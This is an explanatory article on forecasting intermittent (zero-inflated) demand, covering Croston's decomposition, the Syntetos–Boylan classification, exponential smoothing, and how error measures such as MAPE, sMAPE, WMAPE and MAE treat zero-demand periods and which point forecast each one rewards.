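# Zero-inflated demand forecasting and the problem of scoring zeros with sMAPE

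## What is intermittent demand, and how are forecasts of it made and scored?

Intermittent demand is a pattern of demand in which periods with no demand at all fall irregularly among periods with some. Spare parts are the standard case. Suppose a dealer records these monthly orders for a pump seal over one year:

0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2

Customers bought eight seals in total, all in four of the twelve months, and the gaps between those months follow no obvious pattern. The dealer still needs a forecast for next month to decide how many seals to keep on the shelf.

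Researchers agree on this general picture but disagree about when demand counts as intermittent. Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, compared the definitions in use and found that most rely on words such as "many" or "significant" rather than numbers. Some practitioners switch to special methods once 10%, 15% or 20% of periods are zero, but no theory supports any of those thresholds. Svetunkov and Sroginis prefer to call a series intermittent if its non-zero values occur at irregular frequency, whatever the share of zeros. By that definition, a shop that closes every Sunday does not have intermittent demand, because its zeros are predictable. Intermittent demand can be in whole units, such as seals bought one at a time, or fractional, such as the electricity that drivers draw from a car charger.

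The sales record may also show a zero because the seal was out of stock or a clerk failed to enter the sale. Svetunkov and Sroginis call all such cases "stockouts" and warn that a model fitted to them will forecast the stockouts instead of the demand. The theory of intermittent demand assumes that a zero means nobody wanted the product that month, so a forecaster has to clean the data before applying it.

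Each intermittent product brings in little money, but companies hold many of them. Boylan and Syntetos (2021) report in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting* that, in some industries, service parts with intermittent demand account for as much as 60% or 70% of the money tied up in stock. Forecasts that are too high or too low are both expensive. Slow-moving parts run the greatest risk of becoming obsolete before anyone buys them, while in civil aviation a missing part is one of the main reasons an aircraft cannot fly. The US Department of Defense held $93 billion of components, repair parts and similar items in September 2017. Six years earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, named demand forecasting as the leading reason the military accumulated excess stock.

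Intermittent series are also becoming more common. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in the chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* of their textbook *Demand forecasting for executives and professionals*, point to cheaper data storage and wider product ranges. Cheaper storage lets companies keep sales data at shorter intervals, and a product that sells steadily by the week may sell slowly by the day and show mostly zeros by the hour. When a company widens its range by splitting one product into ten variants, it spreads the same customers over ten series, each with fewer sales.

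### Occurrence, size and the cut-offs 1.32 and 0.49

Most work on the subject starts from a decomposition that the British researcher John Croston published in 1972. Demand in period t is a product of two quantities:

yₜ = oₜ × zₜ

Here oₜ is the occurrence, which equals 1 if there is demand in the period and 0 otherwise, and zₜ is the demand size, the quantity demanded when demand occurs. The probability that oₜ equals 1 is p. For the seal, demand occurred in 4 of 12 months, so an estimate of p is 1/3. The sizes were 2, 1, 3 and 2, with an average of 2. Multiplying 1/3 by 2 gives 0.67 seals a month, which is the year's total of 8 divided by 12.

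Two further statistics describe how sparse a series is and how much its demand sizes vary. The average inter-demand interval is the mean number of periods from one demand to the next, counting the period in which the next demand arrives. The seal's intervals are 3, 4, 2 and 3 months (starting the count at the beginning of the year), so the average is 3, the reciprocal of p. The squared coefficient of variation, CV², is the variance of the demand sizes divided by the square of their mean. It does not depend on the unit, so a part sold in hundreds can be compared with a part sold singly. The seal's sizes have variance 0.5 and mean 2, which gives a CV² of 0.125. If the four orders had been for 1, 1, 1 and 9 seals, CV² would have been 1.33.

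Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, used these two statistics to sort products into four categories. (They write p for the average interval, which is the reciprocal of the probability p above.) The table gives the categories and, in brackets, the number of their 3,000 test series in each.

| | CV² up to 0.49 | CV² above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval up to 1.32 periods | Smooth (1,271) | Erratic (441) |
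| Average interval above 1.32 periods | Intermittent (974) | Lumpy (314) |

The seal, with an interval of 3 and a CV² of 0.125, falls in the "intermittent" cell. Forecasters now use this table widely, often as a definition of intermittent demand. When the table was devised, software vendors drew arbitrary lines between slow, lumpy and fast products and then chose a forecasting method for each group. Syntetos and colleagues instead compared forecasting methods first and used the results to set the boundaries. They compared Croston's method, which forecasts sizes and intervals separately, with a corrected version by Syntetos and Boylan. They derived a formula for each method's mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) and worked out for which products one method's error is larger than the other's.

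With the settings forecasters use in practice, the corrected version has the smaller theoretical error whenever the interval exceeds 1.32 or CV² exceeds 0.49. In the remaining corner of the table, neither method always has the smaller error. At a CV² of 0.15, for instance, Croston's method does better only up to an interval of 1.20. The table assigns the whole corner to Croston's method because it usually has the smaller error there and is only slightly worse where it does not. Kostenko and Hyndman showed in 2006 that the exact boundary is a curve, but the simpler rectangular table stayed more popular.

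The cut-offs of 1.32 and 0.49 therefore apply only to the comparison between two formulas. Comparing the corrected version with simple exponential smoothing instead gives an interval cut-off of 1.20. Nor does 1.32 mark where intermittent demand begins. The paper describes all 3,000 of its series, monthly records from the car industry, as intermittent, yet its table labels 1,271 of them "smooth". An interval of 1.32 corresponds to demand in about three periods out of four, so a "smooth" product can have no demand in one month out of five. The tests supported the rule as a guide to which method would do better, but no series in them had an average interval above two months, and many spare parts sell less often than that. Svetunkov and Sroginis complain that practitioners have lost sight of the rule's original purpose. Many sort their products into the four cells and then run a machine-learning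 method that doesn't use the classification.

### One number or a whole distribution

A point forecast is a single number for a period. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every demand that might occur. An artificial product shows the difference, and it will serve as the running example. In any month demand for it occurs with probability 0.3, whatever happened in earlier months, and when it occurs its size is 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. The full predictive distribution is short:

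| Demand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this much or less | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The mean, or the average over many months, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units. The median is the middle value, with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Zero alone has probability 0.7, so the median is 0. Both are valid summaries of the same distribution, and they differ because most months have no demand while a few have demand for several units. With an average interval of 3.3 months and a CV² of 0.17, the product falls in the same cell of the table as the pump seal.

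A quantile generalises the median. The 90% quantile is the smallest number that demand stays at or below with a probability of at least 0.9. Here it is 2, and the 95% quantile is 3. Stock decisions should be based on quantiles rather than the mean. If the dealer can restock at the start of each month and wants to serve every customer in nine months out of ten, the dealer needs to start each month with 2 units. Stocking the mean, rounded up to 1, would leave some customer unserved in two months out of ten. The mean is still useful for other purposes, such as budgeting for about seven units over a year.

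Kolassa and colleagues compare two products, one that sells a single unit every ten weeks and one that sells ten units at once every hundred weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, so a point forecast of 0.1 is accurate for both, but a shop that wants to be ready for the next order needs one unit of the first and ten of the second. For stock planning, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, therefore ask for a predictive distribution that covers only non-negative values, puts some probability exactly at zero, and has a long upper tail to allow for rare large orders.

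The easiest way to get a forecast distribution is to count how often each level of demand occurred. In the pump seal's history, 8 months of 12 had no demand, 1 had a demand of one, 2 had a demand of two and 1 had a demand of three, and a forecaster can use those shares as the probabilities for every future month. This static distribution has a 90% quantile of 2 and a 95% quantile of 3. It ignores the order of the months, so it cannot adapt if customers begin to buy more often. This doesn't matter in the running example, where the chances never change and the counted shares would converge to the true probabilities with a long enough history. Damato and colleagues include this method as a baseline, under the name "in-sample quantiles", and note that it often competes well on real intermittent series despite its simplicity.

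### Simple exponential smoothing

For point forecasts the usual starting point is simple exponential smoothing, which some authors call the exponentially weighted moving average. The forecaster corrects the last forecast by a fraction α of its error:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + α(yₜ − fₜ) = (1 − α)fₜ + αyₜ

Here f is the forecast, y the demand and α a number between 0 and 1. The forecast is a weighted average of all past demands, in which the latest has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. A large α makes the forecast follow recent demand closely, and a small α keeps it close to a long-run average. According to Kolassa and colleagues, values up to about 0.2 typically work well for product demand. The method dates from the 1950s, yet it did better than 92.5% of the entries in the M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast retail sales.

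For the pump seal, with α = 0.1 and a first forecast of 0.60, the forecast falls to 0.49 by the third month, when two seals sell. It rises to 0.64 for the fourth month, then falls to 0.46 by the seventh, when the next order comes. After the December sale it is 0.72. Each month without a sale multiplies the forecast by 0.9, so it never reaches zero, and another year without orders would still leave it at about 0.20.

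The saw-tooth shape makes forecasts too high just after a sale. In the running example, the forecasts correctly average 0.6 over all months, but those made just after a sale average 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74, which is 23% too high. Many companies reorder at that moment because the sale has run down their stock. Croston identified this bias in 1972, which led him to propose smoothing the sizes of sales and the intervals between them separately. Kolassa and colleagues add that it seldom makes sense for the forecast to decline during a run of zeros. It should stay flat if many customers buy independently and rarely, because the chance of an order is then the same every month. If a few customers restock when they run out, the forecast should rise, because an order becomes more likely as the months pass.

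### Measuring the error

To compare methods, forecasters average the errors over n periods. The two plainest measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − fₜ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − fₜ)²

Squaring errors gives large misses far more weight, so the forecast with the lower MAE can have the higher MSE. In an example from Kolassa and colleagues, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 has an MAE of 1 and an MSE of 1. A forecast that alternates with demand but is always half a unit too low has an MAE of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.25. If demand in one of the low months is 20 instead of 10, the alternating forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25.

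Both measures are in units of the product (squared units, for the MSE), which makes them awkward across a range of products. An MAE of 15 is excellent for an item that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. Percentage errors remove the scale. The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the demand of its period:

MAPE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − fₜ| / yₜ

A forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 is off by 25%. Managers find this percentage easy to read, and MAPE is very common in business.

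When demand is zero, the percentage error is infinite for any positive forecast and undefined for a forecast of zero, because the calculation divides by demand. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) has both infinite and undefined entries in its tables of results. For the pump seal, eight of the twelve terms in the sum would be unusable.

Some software drops those periods and averages the rest. The table gives scores calculated this way for two constant forecasts of demand for the seal, one equal to its mean demand and the other to its mean order size.

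| Forecast for every month | MAE | MSE | MAPE, zero months dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.83 | 33% |

The forecast of 2 adds up to 24 seals over a year in which customers bought 8, yet it gets a much better MAPE because the eight months in which it was badly wrong are excluded. Kolassa and colleagues reject excluding these months because doing so treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good whenever demand is zero, although a company that produced the forecast amount would be left with very different amounts of unsold stock. Another common fix, the symmetric MAPE or sMAPE, keeps every period and divides the error by the average of demand and forecast, so the denominator is zero only when both are zero.

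## What does sMAPE do when demand is zero?

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong proposed the measure in 1985 to solve a problem that had nothing to do with zeros. MAPE divides by demand alone, so the same miss gets a different score depending on which of the two numbers is the demand. A forecast of 100 against a demand of 150 is off by 33%, while a forecast of 150 against a demand of 100 is off by 50%. Forecasters who want a good MAPE therefore have a reason to aim low. Armstrong divided by the average of demand and forecast instead, which gives 40% in both cases:

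sMAPE = (1/n) Σ 2|yₜ − fₜ| / (|yₜ| + |fₜ|)

Chen and Yang gave this modern form of the measure in 2004. The statistician Rob Hyndman traced its history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. Armstrong's original formula had no absolute values in the denominator. Flores published a version in 1986 that was exactly half as large. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993, with |y + f| in the denominator, then returned to Armstrong's denominator for the M3 forecasting competition, whose results appeared in 2000. The absolute values matter only when data or forecasts can be negative, as in some of the examples in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, where an "absolute" percentage error is negative. For demand, all these versions agree apart from the factor of two. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of them.

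The factor of two still causes confusion. Oracle's documentation page *sMAPE* gives the halved formula, which runs from 0% to 100%. The Python library permetrics offers both the full and halved versions, each as a ratio or a percentage, and its manual page, *SMAPE*, credits the halved one to Makridakis rather than Flores. A reported sMAPE of 60% can therefore be fairly good or poor, depending on the version. The scores below use the full version and run from 0 to 2.

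sMAPE is symmetric only in that swapping demand and forecast leaves the score unchanged. Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999 that it scores equal errors above and below the same demand differently. If demand is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so sMAPE penalizes forecasting too low slightly more. The documentation for both permetrics and AutoGluon, a machine-learning library, incorrectly states that it penalizes forecasting too high more.

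sMAPE became popular in the M3 competition, where every series was positive, so nobody had to decide how to score a period without demand.

### The arithmetic of a single period

When demand is zero and the forecast f is positive, the absolute error and the sum in the denominator both equal f. The sMAPE term for that period is therefore 2f/f, which is 2 for any positive forecast.

| | Forecast 0 | Forecast 0.01 | Forecast 1 | Forecast 10 |
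|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 0 | 0/0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Demand 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Demand 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Demand 3 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

When demand is zero, sMAPE gives any nonzero forecast the worst possible score, whether it misses by a hundredth of a unit or by ten units. A forecast of zero gets the same score whenever there is any demand, whether one unit or a thousand. A forecast of 0.01 scores badly at all of these demand levels, although it is almost exactly right in a month without demand.

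The pump seal had no orders in eight months of twelve. Any forecast that is always positive scores 2 in each of those months, so its sMAPE is at least 16/12 = 1.33, and it differs from other positive forecasts only in its scores for the remaining four months. A constant forecast of 2, the average order size, scores 1.42, while a constant forecast of 0.67, the average demand, scores 1.64. The threefold over-forecast therefore gets the better score, as it does under MAPE when software drops the zero months, even though sMAPE includes them all.

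Simple exponential smoothing never forecasts exactly zero, so it receives the maximum sMAPE error in every month without demand. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) concludes that scoring intermittent series with sMAPE in effect requires a method that predicts exact zeros, and suggests a zero-inflated model as an example. That advice assumes that correctly forecasting zero improves the score, but sMAPE is then 0/0, so the result depends on how the scorer handles that case.

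### Conventions for a both-zero period

A scorer can treat a period in which demand and forecast are both zero in any of these ways:

- (a) Count the term as 0, the score of a perfect forecast.
- (b) Leave the term out of the sum but still divide by the full number of periods. Adding nothing is the same as adding 0, so the result always equals (a).
- (c) Leave the period out of both the sum and the count, and average over the periods that remain.
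- (d) Count the term as 2, like any other period without demand.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 2 seals for every month, which gives a score of 1.42. If the forecaster then changes the January forecast to 0, the correct value, the score falls to 1.26 under (a) and (b) and to 1.37 under (c), but stays at 1.42 under (d).

Suppose the average over n periods is m, and one period with zero demand has a nonzero forecast, so its term is 2. Correcting that forecast to zero lowers the average by 2/n under (a), which replaces the term with 0, and by (2 − m)/(n − 1) under (c), which removes the term. The improvement under (c) therefore depends on the other periods. It is large if the forecasts there are good, and zero if every other term is already 2.

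The choice matters much more over a whole year. The last row of the next table is for a hypothetical forecaster who knows which months will have orders but not how large the orders will be.

| Forecast for the pump seal | sMAPE, (a) or (b) | sMAPE, (c) | sMAPE, (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every month | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 every month | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.67 every month | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
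| 2 every month | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 in months with orders, 0 otherwise | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1.42 |

Forecasts of 0 and 0.01 seals a month differ by 0.12 seals over the year, which is too little to change any stock manager's decisions. Yet under (a), the forecast of 0 scores 0.67 and the forecast of 0.01 scores 1.99. Always forecasting zero is the best of the four constant forecasts under (a) and the worst under (c) and (d).

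Under convention (d), the imaginary forecaster gains nothing from knowing when demand will occur. Each month without demand adds 2 to everybody's total, so the forecaster who knows the timing ties with one who predicts 2 seals every month. Ranking forecasts under (d) is equivalent to ignoring all the months without demand. Under convention (c), the forecaster who knows the timing scores better because they avoid eight terms of 2.

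But (c) averages different forecasts over different sets of months, four for the forecaster who knows the timing and twelve for the constant forecast of 2. If a product sells nothing during the whole test period, a forecaster who correctly predicts zero throughout has no terms to average and so gets no score.

The convention can also change which of two ordinary methods scores better. The naive method forecasts that each month's demand will equal the previous month's. From February to December, the seal's naive forecast and its demand are both zero in four months. In each of the other seven, exactly one of them is zero, which scores 2. Under (a), the naive method averages 1.27, better than the 1.61 of a constant forecast of 0.67 over the same months. Under (c), the naive method averages 2.00, worse than the constant forecast, which still averages 1.61.

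### What software and competitions do

Most software that handles this case uses convention (a), either explicitly or through a small constant. permetrics sets the term to 0 in all four of its versions. Hugging Face's *sMAPE* (2022), from the AI company's evaluation library, replaces any zero in the denominator with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. When demand and forecast are both zero, the numerator is still 0, so the term becomes 0. Yohou, a forecasting library, gets the same result by adding 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. With constants this small, a forecast of 0.01 still scores 2.00 in a month without demand. Some modified versions of sMAPE use much larger constants to reduce this penalty.

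The R package Metrics has no convention for periods when forecast and actual demand are both zero. According to its manual page, Quantargo's *smape*, the term for such a period is NaN (undefined). One NaN makes the whole average undefined, so a single correctly forecast zero can leave a year of forecasts without a score. A user who then tells the software to skip undefined values has chosen (c), and a user who replaces them with 0 has chosen (a), perhaps without realizing it.

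Written instructions can be just as ambiguous. One common rule is to ignore undefined terms in the sum. Taken literally, this is (b), because the number of periods stays the same, but a programmer who deletes those periods before averaging gets (c). For the pump seal with a forecast of zero, (b) gives 0.67 and (c) gives 2.00. A published sMAPE for intermittent demand is hard to interpret unless the paper states the rule.

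Forecasting competitions give little guidance on how sMAPE should treat zeros. The M3 data contained none, and M5, the retail sales contest, used a scaled squared error instead of sMAPE to score point forecasts. AutoGluon includes sMAPE but warns users to apply it only when all series are positive, and calls it "poorly suited" to intermittent series that contain zeros.

### Kolassa's case against sMAPE

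Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, says that nobody should use sMAPE, which he calls "either unnecessary or dangerous". He observes that it looks like a good replacement for MAPE on slow-selling products because zero demand no longer makes the score undefined, but the score is then 2 "regardless of the forecast". He adds that sMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts when demand comes in whole units, and that when demand is intermittent enough, it rewards a forecast of zero, which is typically useless.

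The phrase "regardless of the forecast" holds for every positive forecast. It holds for a forecast of zero only under convention (d), which none of the packages above uses and which would contradict Kolassa's point that sMAPE rewards zero forecasts on intermittent series. If a period with zero demand and a zero forecast scored 2, a forecast of zero would score 2 in every period, whatever the demand, and could never be the best choice. Kolassa's criticisms are consistent if "regardless of the forecast" means "for any positive forecast" and a period where both values are zero scores 0.

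Hewamalage and colleagues are also less convinced that sMAPE has solved division by zero. They note that when demand is close to zero, a decent forecast probably is too, so the denominator can still be zero. sMAPE is undefined only when the forecast for a month without demand is also zero, whereas MAPE is undefined for every month without demand.

### MAPE with the zero periods dropped

*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commercial packages calculate MAPE only over the periods with demand. Researchers also use this truncated MAPE, and *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) includes it alongside sMAPE and several other measures.

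Truncated MAPE drops every period with zero demand, so it never penalizes a forecaster for predicting demand in a period that had none. Convention (c) does, because it drops a period only if demand and the forecast were both zero. An always-zero forecast scores exactly 100% under truncated MAPE, because its error in each remaining period equals the demand.

Prestwich and colleagues tested the truncated MAPE on simulated demand. In one experiment, customers bought in about one period out of five, almost always a single unit, so average demand was close to 0.2. Over 100,000 periods, simple exponential smoothing scored 79.8% and a corrected version of Croston's method scored 80.1%. The researchers count this as a failure of the measure because they assume Croston's method is better for intermittent demand. The 0.3-point gap is weak evidence either way, but the size of both scores is a bigger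 problem for the measure. A forecast equal to the true average of 0.2 misses a demand of 1 by 80%, so even a perfect estimate of the average would score about 80%. A forecast of one unit in every period, five times the average demand, would have scored almost 0%.

Hewamalage and colleagues add that once the zero periods are removed, the measure no longer targets the mean, the median or any other meaningful summary of demand. A company that uses the truncated MAPE to choose among forecasts is therefore choosing as if the product sold every month. In *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, Kolassa (2023) warns that MAPE's long-known faults are becoming more serious as forecasting practice changes.

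### Dividing once, by total demand

Both percentage measures run into trouble because they divide separately in each period. The weighted MAPE, which different authors abbreviate as WMAPE or WAPE, adds up the errors first and divides once:

WMAPE = Σ |yₜ − fₜ| / Σ yₜ

When demand and forecast are both zero, the period adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of WMAPE, so it needs no special rule for 0/0. In a month without demand, a forecast of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the total error and a forecast of 10 adds 10. The table compares WMAPE with the truncated MAPE for the same five forecasts of the pump seal.

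| Forecast for the pump seal | MAPE, zero months dropped | WMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every month | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 every month | 99% | 100.5% |
| 0.67 every month | 61% | 133% |
| 2 every month | 33% | 225% |
| 2 in months with orders, 0 otherwise | 33% | 25% |

WMAPE gives nearly equal scores to forecasts of 0 and 0.01. It penalizes the constant forecast of 2 for the unsold seals and gives a better score to a forecaster who knows when orders will come.

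A product's total error divided by its total demand can't be calculated when demand over the test period is zero, which Hewamalage and colleagues describe as not that rare for very intermittent products and short test periods. A company can avoid this by summing errors and demand across all its products before dividing, but the products with the largest volumes then dominate the result.

WMAPE's other weakness is that it can favor a forecast of zero. It equals the mean absolute error (MAE) divided by mean demand, so for a single product it ranks forecasts exactly as the MAE does. In the table, a forecast of no seals scores 100%, which is better than the 133% for a forecast that gets the year's total right.

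## Which forecast does each error measure reward?

Forecasting zero pump seals gets a better WMAPE than forecasting the correct average because WMAPE adds up absolute errors. The median of demand minimizes expected absolute error, and for the pump seal the median is zero. The mean minimizes expected squared error, and the percentage measures have other best forecasts. These differences remain even if the forecaster knows the exact probability of every possible demand.

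Under the general principle in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), a forecaster starts from a predictive distribution and reports the point forecast that would have the lowest average score if the distribution were right. Gneiting calls a measure "consistent" for a summary of the distribution, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest average score.

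Gneiting's simulation shows what goes wrong when a forecast does not match the measure used to score it. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset on 100,000 successive days. The "statistician" knows how the data arise and reports the true mean for each day, the "optimist" always predicts 5, and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because the asset's distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. If the statistician had reported the median instead, their absolute error would have been 0.86, lower than the pessimist's.

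Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the measure in advance or say which summary they want. Stephan Kolassa made a similar argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. As Hewamalage and colleagues summarize the argument, a company that uses several measures needs several forecasts for the same period.

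### The mean, the median and zero

The expected squared error of a forecast f has two parts:

expected squared error = variance of demand + (mean − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the second part is zero when f equals the mean. In the running example, demand occurs with probability 0.3 and is then equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 units, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1.04. A forecast of 0.6 therefore has an expected squared error of 1.04, and a forecast of 0 has 1.04 + 0.36 = 1.40.

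For absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises the forecast from zero to a small amount d, less than the smallest possible order. The error grows by d in every month without demand and shrinks by d in every month with demand. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

(1 − p)d − pd = (1 − 2p)d

If p is below one half, this is positive, so the higher forecast is worse. Raising the forecast past the smallest order size makes it too high in even more months, so zero, which is also the median, is the best forecast. In the running example, raising the forecast from 0 to 0.6 increases the expected absolute error from 0.60 to 0.84.

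This condition does not depend on order sizes. If a part sells 1,000 units in each of four months out of ten and none in the other six, its mean demand is 400 a month, but the best forecast under absolute error is still zero.

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, has the same best forecast as the MAE. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed MASE as the best available measure. MASE divides the MAE by the average absolute change from one period to the next in the product's history, which is the average error the naive method would have made over that history. That divisor is the same for every forecast of the product, and Gneiting notes that multiplying a score by a positive constant leaves the best forecast unchanged.

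Kolassa and colleagues' textbook chapter *Error measures* uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent purchases, to illustrate the problem. Products with mean demands of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units all have a median of zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE for each, although the third sells twelve times as much as the first. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, calls the MAE, MASE and WMAPE "inherently unsuitable for count data".

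Companies nevertheless use absolute and percentage errors far more than squared errors. Gneiting collected four business surveys. In the most recent, published in 2007, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, 36% used absolute errors and 9% used squared errors.

### How zero forecasts do in tests

Prestwich and colleagues included a method that always forecasts zero in their simulations. When one-unit orders occurred in about one period out of five, it had an MAE of 0.20, against 0.32 for both simple exponential smoothing and the corrected Croston method. It also had the highest MSE, at 0.20 against 0.17 and 0.16 for the other two. In another experiment, demand occurred in half of all periods, and all three methods had an MAE of 0.50. This tie follows from the formula above, because 1 − 2p is zero when p is one half.

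Results on real data are similar. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) reports both kinds of error on five datasets. Its squared measure, RMSSE, divides the MSE by the naive method's mean squared error over the product's history, then takes the square root.

| Dataset | MAE, always zero | MAE, corrected Croston | RMSSE, always zero | RMSSE, corrected Croston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Retail | 4.75 | 6.20 | 4.81 | 5.07 |
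| M5 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
| Auto | 4.14 | 3.33 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Carparts | 0.387 | 0.663 | 1.095 | 1.094 |
| RAF | 1.17 | 2.65 | 1.635 | 1.627 |

On the Online Retail, Carparts and RAF datasets, always forecasting zero has the lowest MAE of any method in the study. On RAF, its MAE is less than half that of the corrected Croston method, but its RMSSE is slightly worse. The study shows the zero forecast only as a check on the measures and leaves it out of the rankings.

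On the Online Retail data, the zero forecast also beats the corrected Croston method on squared error. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true mean, but a method's estimate of that mean can be far off. A constant forecast has a higher expected squared error than a forecast of zero once it exceeds twice the true mean.

*When Should a World Model Move?* (2026) divided 2,674 monthly car-parts series into a sparse and a dense group, using a cutoff of about three quarters of past months with zero demand. It then calculated which forecast had the lowest absolute error in each group, and the result was zero for both. The paper set aside the next twelve months for calibration and tested the zero forecast on the twelve months after that. The zero forecast had an MAE of 0.391, compared with 0.539 for the average of the previous year and 0.573 for repeating the previous month's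 demand.

The measure also affects how a modern forecasting model compares with simple benchmarks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on a very large collection of time series and released in August 2026. In one of their simulations, demand occurs with probability 0.3, as in the running example, but averages five units when it does. TimesFM-3 showed no advantage there over simple benchmarks built from the history. Because demand occurs in fewer than half of all periods, the forecast with the best expected MASE is zero, while the best under squared error is the mean, 1.5 units. TimesFM-3 reports the median of its predictive distribution as its point forecast, so MASE is the fairer test of it, but even a perfect version of the model could only have tied on MASE with a forecast of zero in every period.

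Hewamalage and colleagues doubt that the choice of measure always matters this much. They cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which found that many error measures agree on the best methods when the sample is large, and that fitting a model with one measure and judging it by another made little difference. A company may also want a single forecast that does reasonably well on every measure. But measures agree most easily when demand is roughly symmetric, because the mean and median then coincide. Intermittent demand is heavily skewed, and a large sample does not make the measures agree. Prestwich and colleagues scored each method over 100,000 periods, and the zero forecast still ranked first on MAE and last on MSE.

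### When sMAPE rewards a forecast of zero

MAPE divides each error by that period's demand. Gneiting showed that the best forecast under MAPE is the median of a new distribution, made by dividing the probability of each demand by its size and rescaling the results to add up to one. This gives small demands more weight, so the best forecast falls. For a fair die, whose mean is 3.5, a forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71% and a forecast of 2 has 52%, according to *Error measures*. In the running example with the zero months dropped, the sizes 1, 2 and 3 get weights in the ratio 6:3:2. Size 1 has more than half the total weight, so the best forecast is 1.

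sMAPE divides by a sum that includes the forecast itself. Gneiting's general result does not cover that case, but the answer is easy to derive. Under convention (a), which scores a both-zero period as perfect, a forecast of zero costs nothing in months without demand and 2 in months with demand. Its expected score is

2p

A positive forecast costs 2 in every month without demand. In months with demand its cost depends on the order size. Let m be the lowest average cost that any positive forecast can achieve in those months. The best positive forecast then has an expected score of

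2(1 − p) + pm

Zero has the lower score if 2p < 2(1 − p) + pm. Collecting the terms in p gives p(4 − m) < 2, or

p < 2 / (4 − m)

In the running example, a forecast of 2 has an error of 0.667 when the order is for one unit, 0 when it is for two and 0.4 when it is for three, which averages 0.356. Forecasts of 1 and 3 average 0.556 and 0.467, so m is 0.356 and the threshold is 2/3.644 = 0.549. Since p is only 0.3, well below the threshold, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected error.

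The threshold depends on how much order sizes vary relative to one another. The next table gives the threshold for four products, assuming each product's listed order sizes are equally likely.

| Possible order sizes | Best positive forecast | m | Zero has the best sMAPE if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | That size | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.356 | 0.549 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.556 |
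| 1, 10, 100 | 10 | 1.091 | 0.688 |

Since m cannot be negative, the threshold is always at least one half. Under convention (a), sMAPE therefore rewards a forecast of zero whenever absolute error does (apart from ties), and also for some products that sell in most months. For example, if the product in the last row sells in two months out of three, it averages about 25 units a month, but a forecast of zero still has a lower sMAPE (133%) than the best positive forecast (139%).

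The threshold doesn't depend on the unit of sale, because multiplying every order and forecast by 100 leaves each sMAPE term unchanged. If the probability of demand varies over time, the comparison applies to each month separately, using that month's p.

The result reverses under conventions (c) and (d). A constant forecast of zero then scores 200%, as with the pump seal, no matter how rare demand is. The scores of positive forecasts stay the same.

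The next table gives the expected scores of four constant forecasts in the running example.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MAPE, zero months dropped | sMAPE, (a) | sMAPE, (c) or (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | **0.60** | 100% | **60%** | 200% |
| 0.6 | **1.04** | 0.84 | 63% | 169% | 169% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | **39%** | 157% | 157% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 44% | 151% | **151%** |

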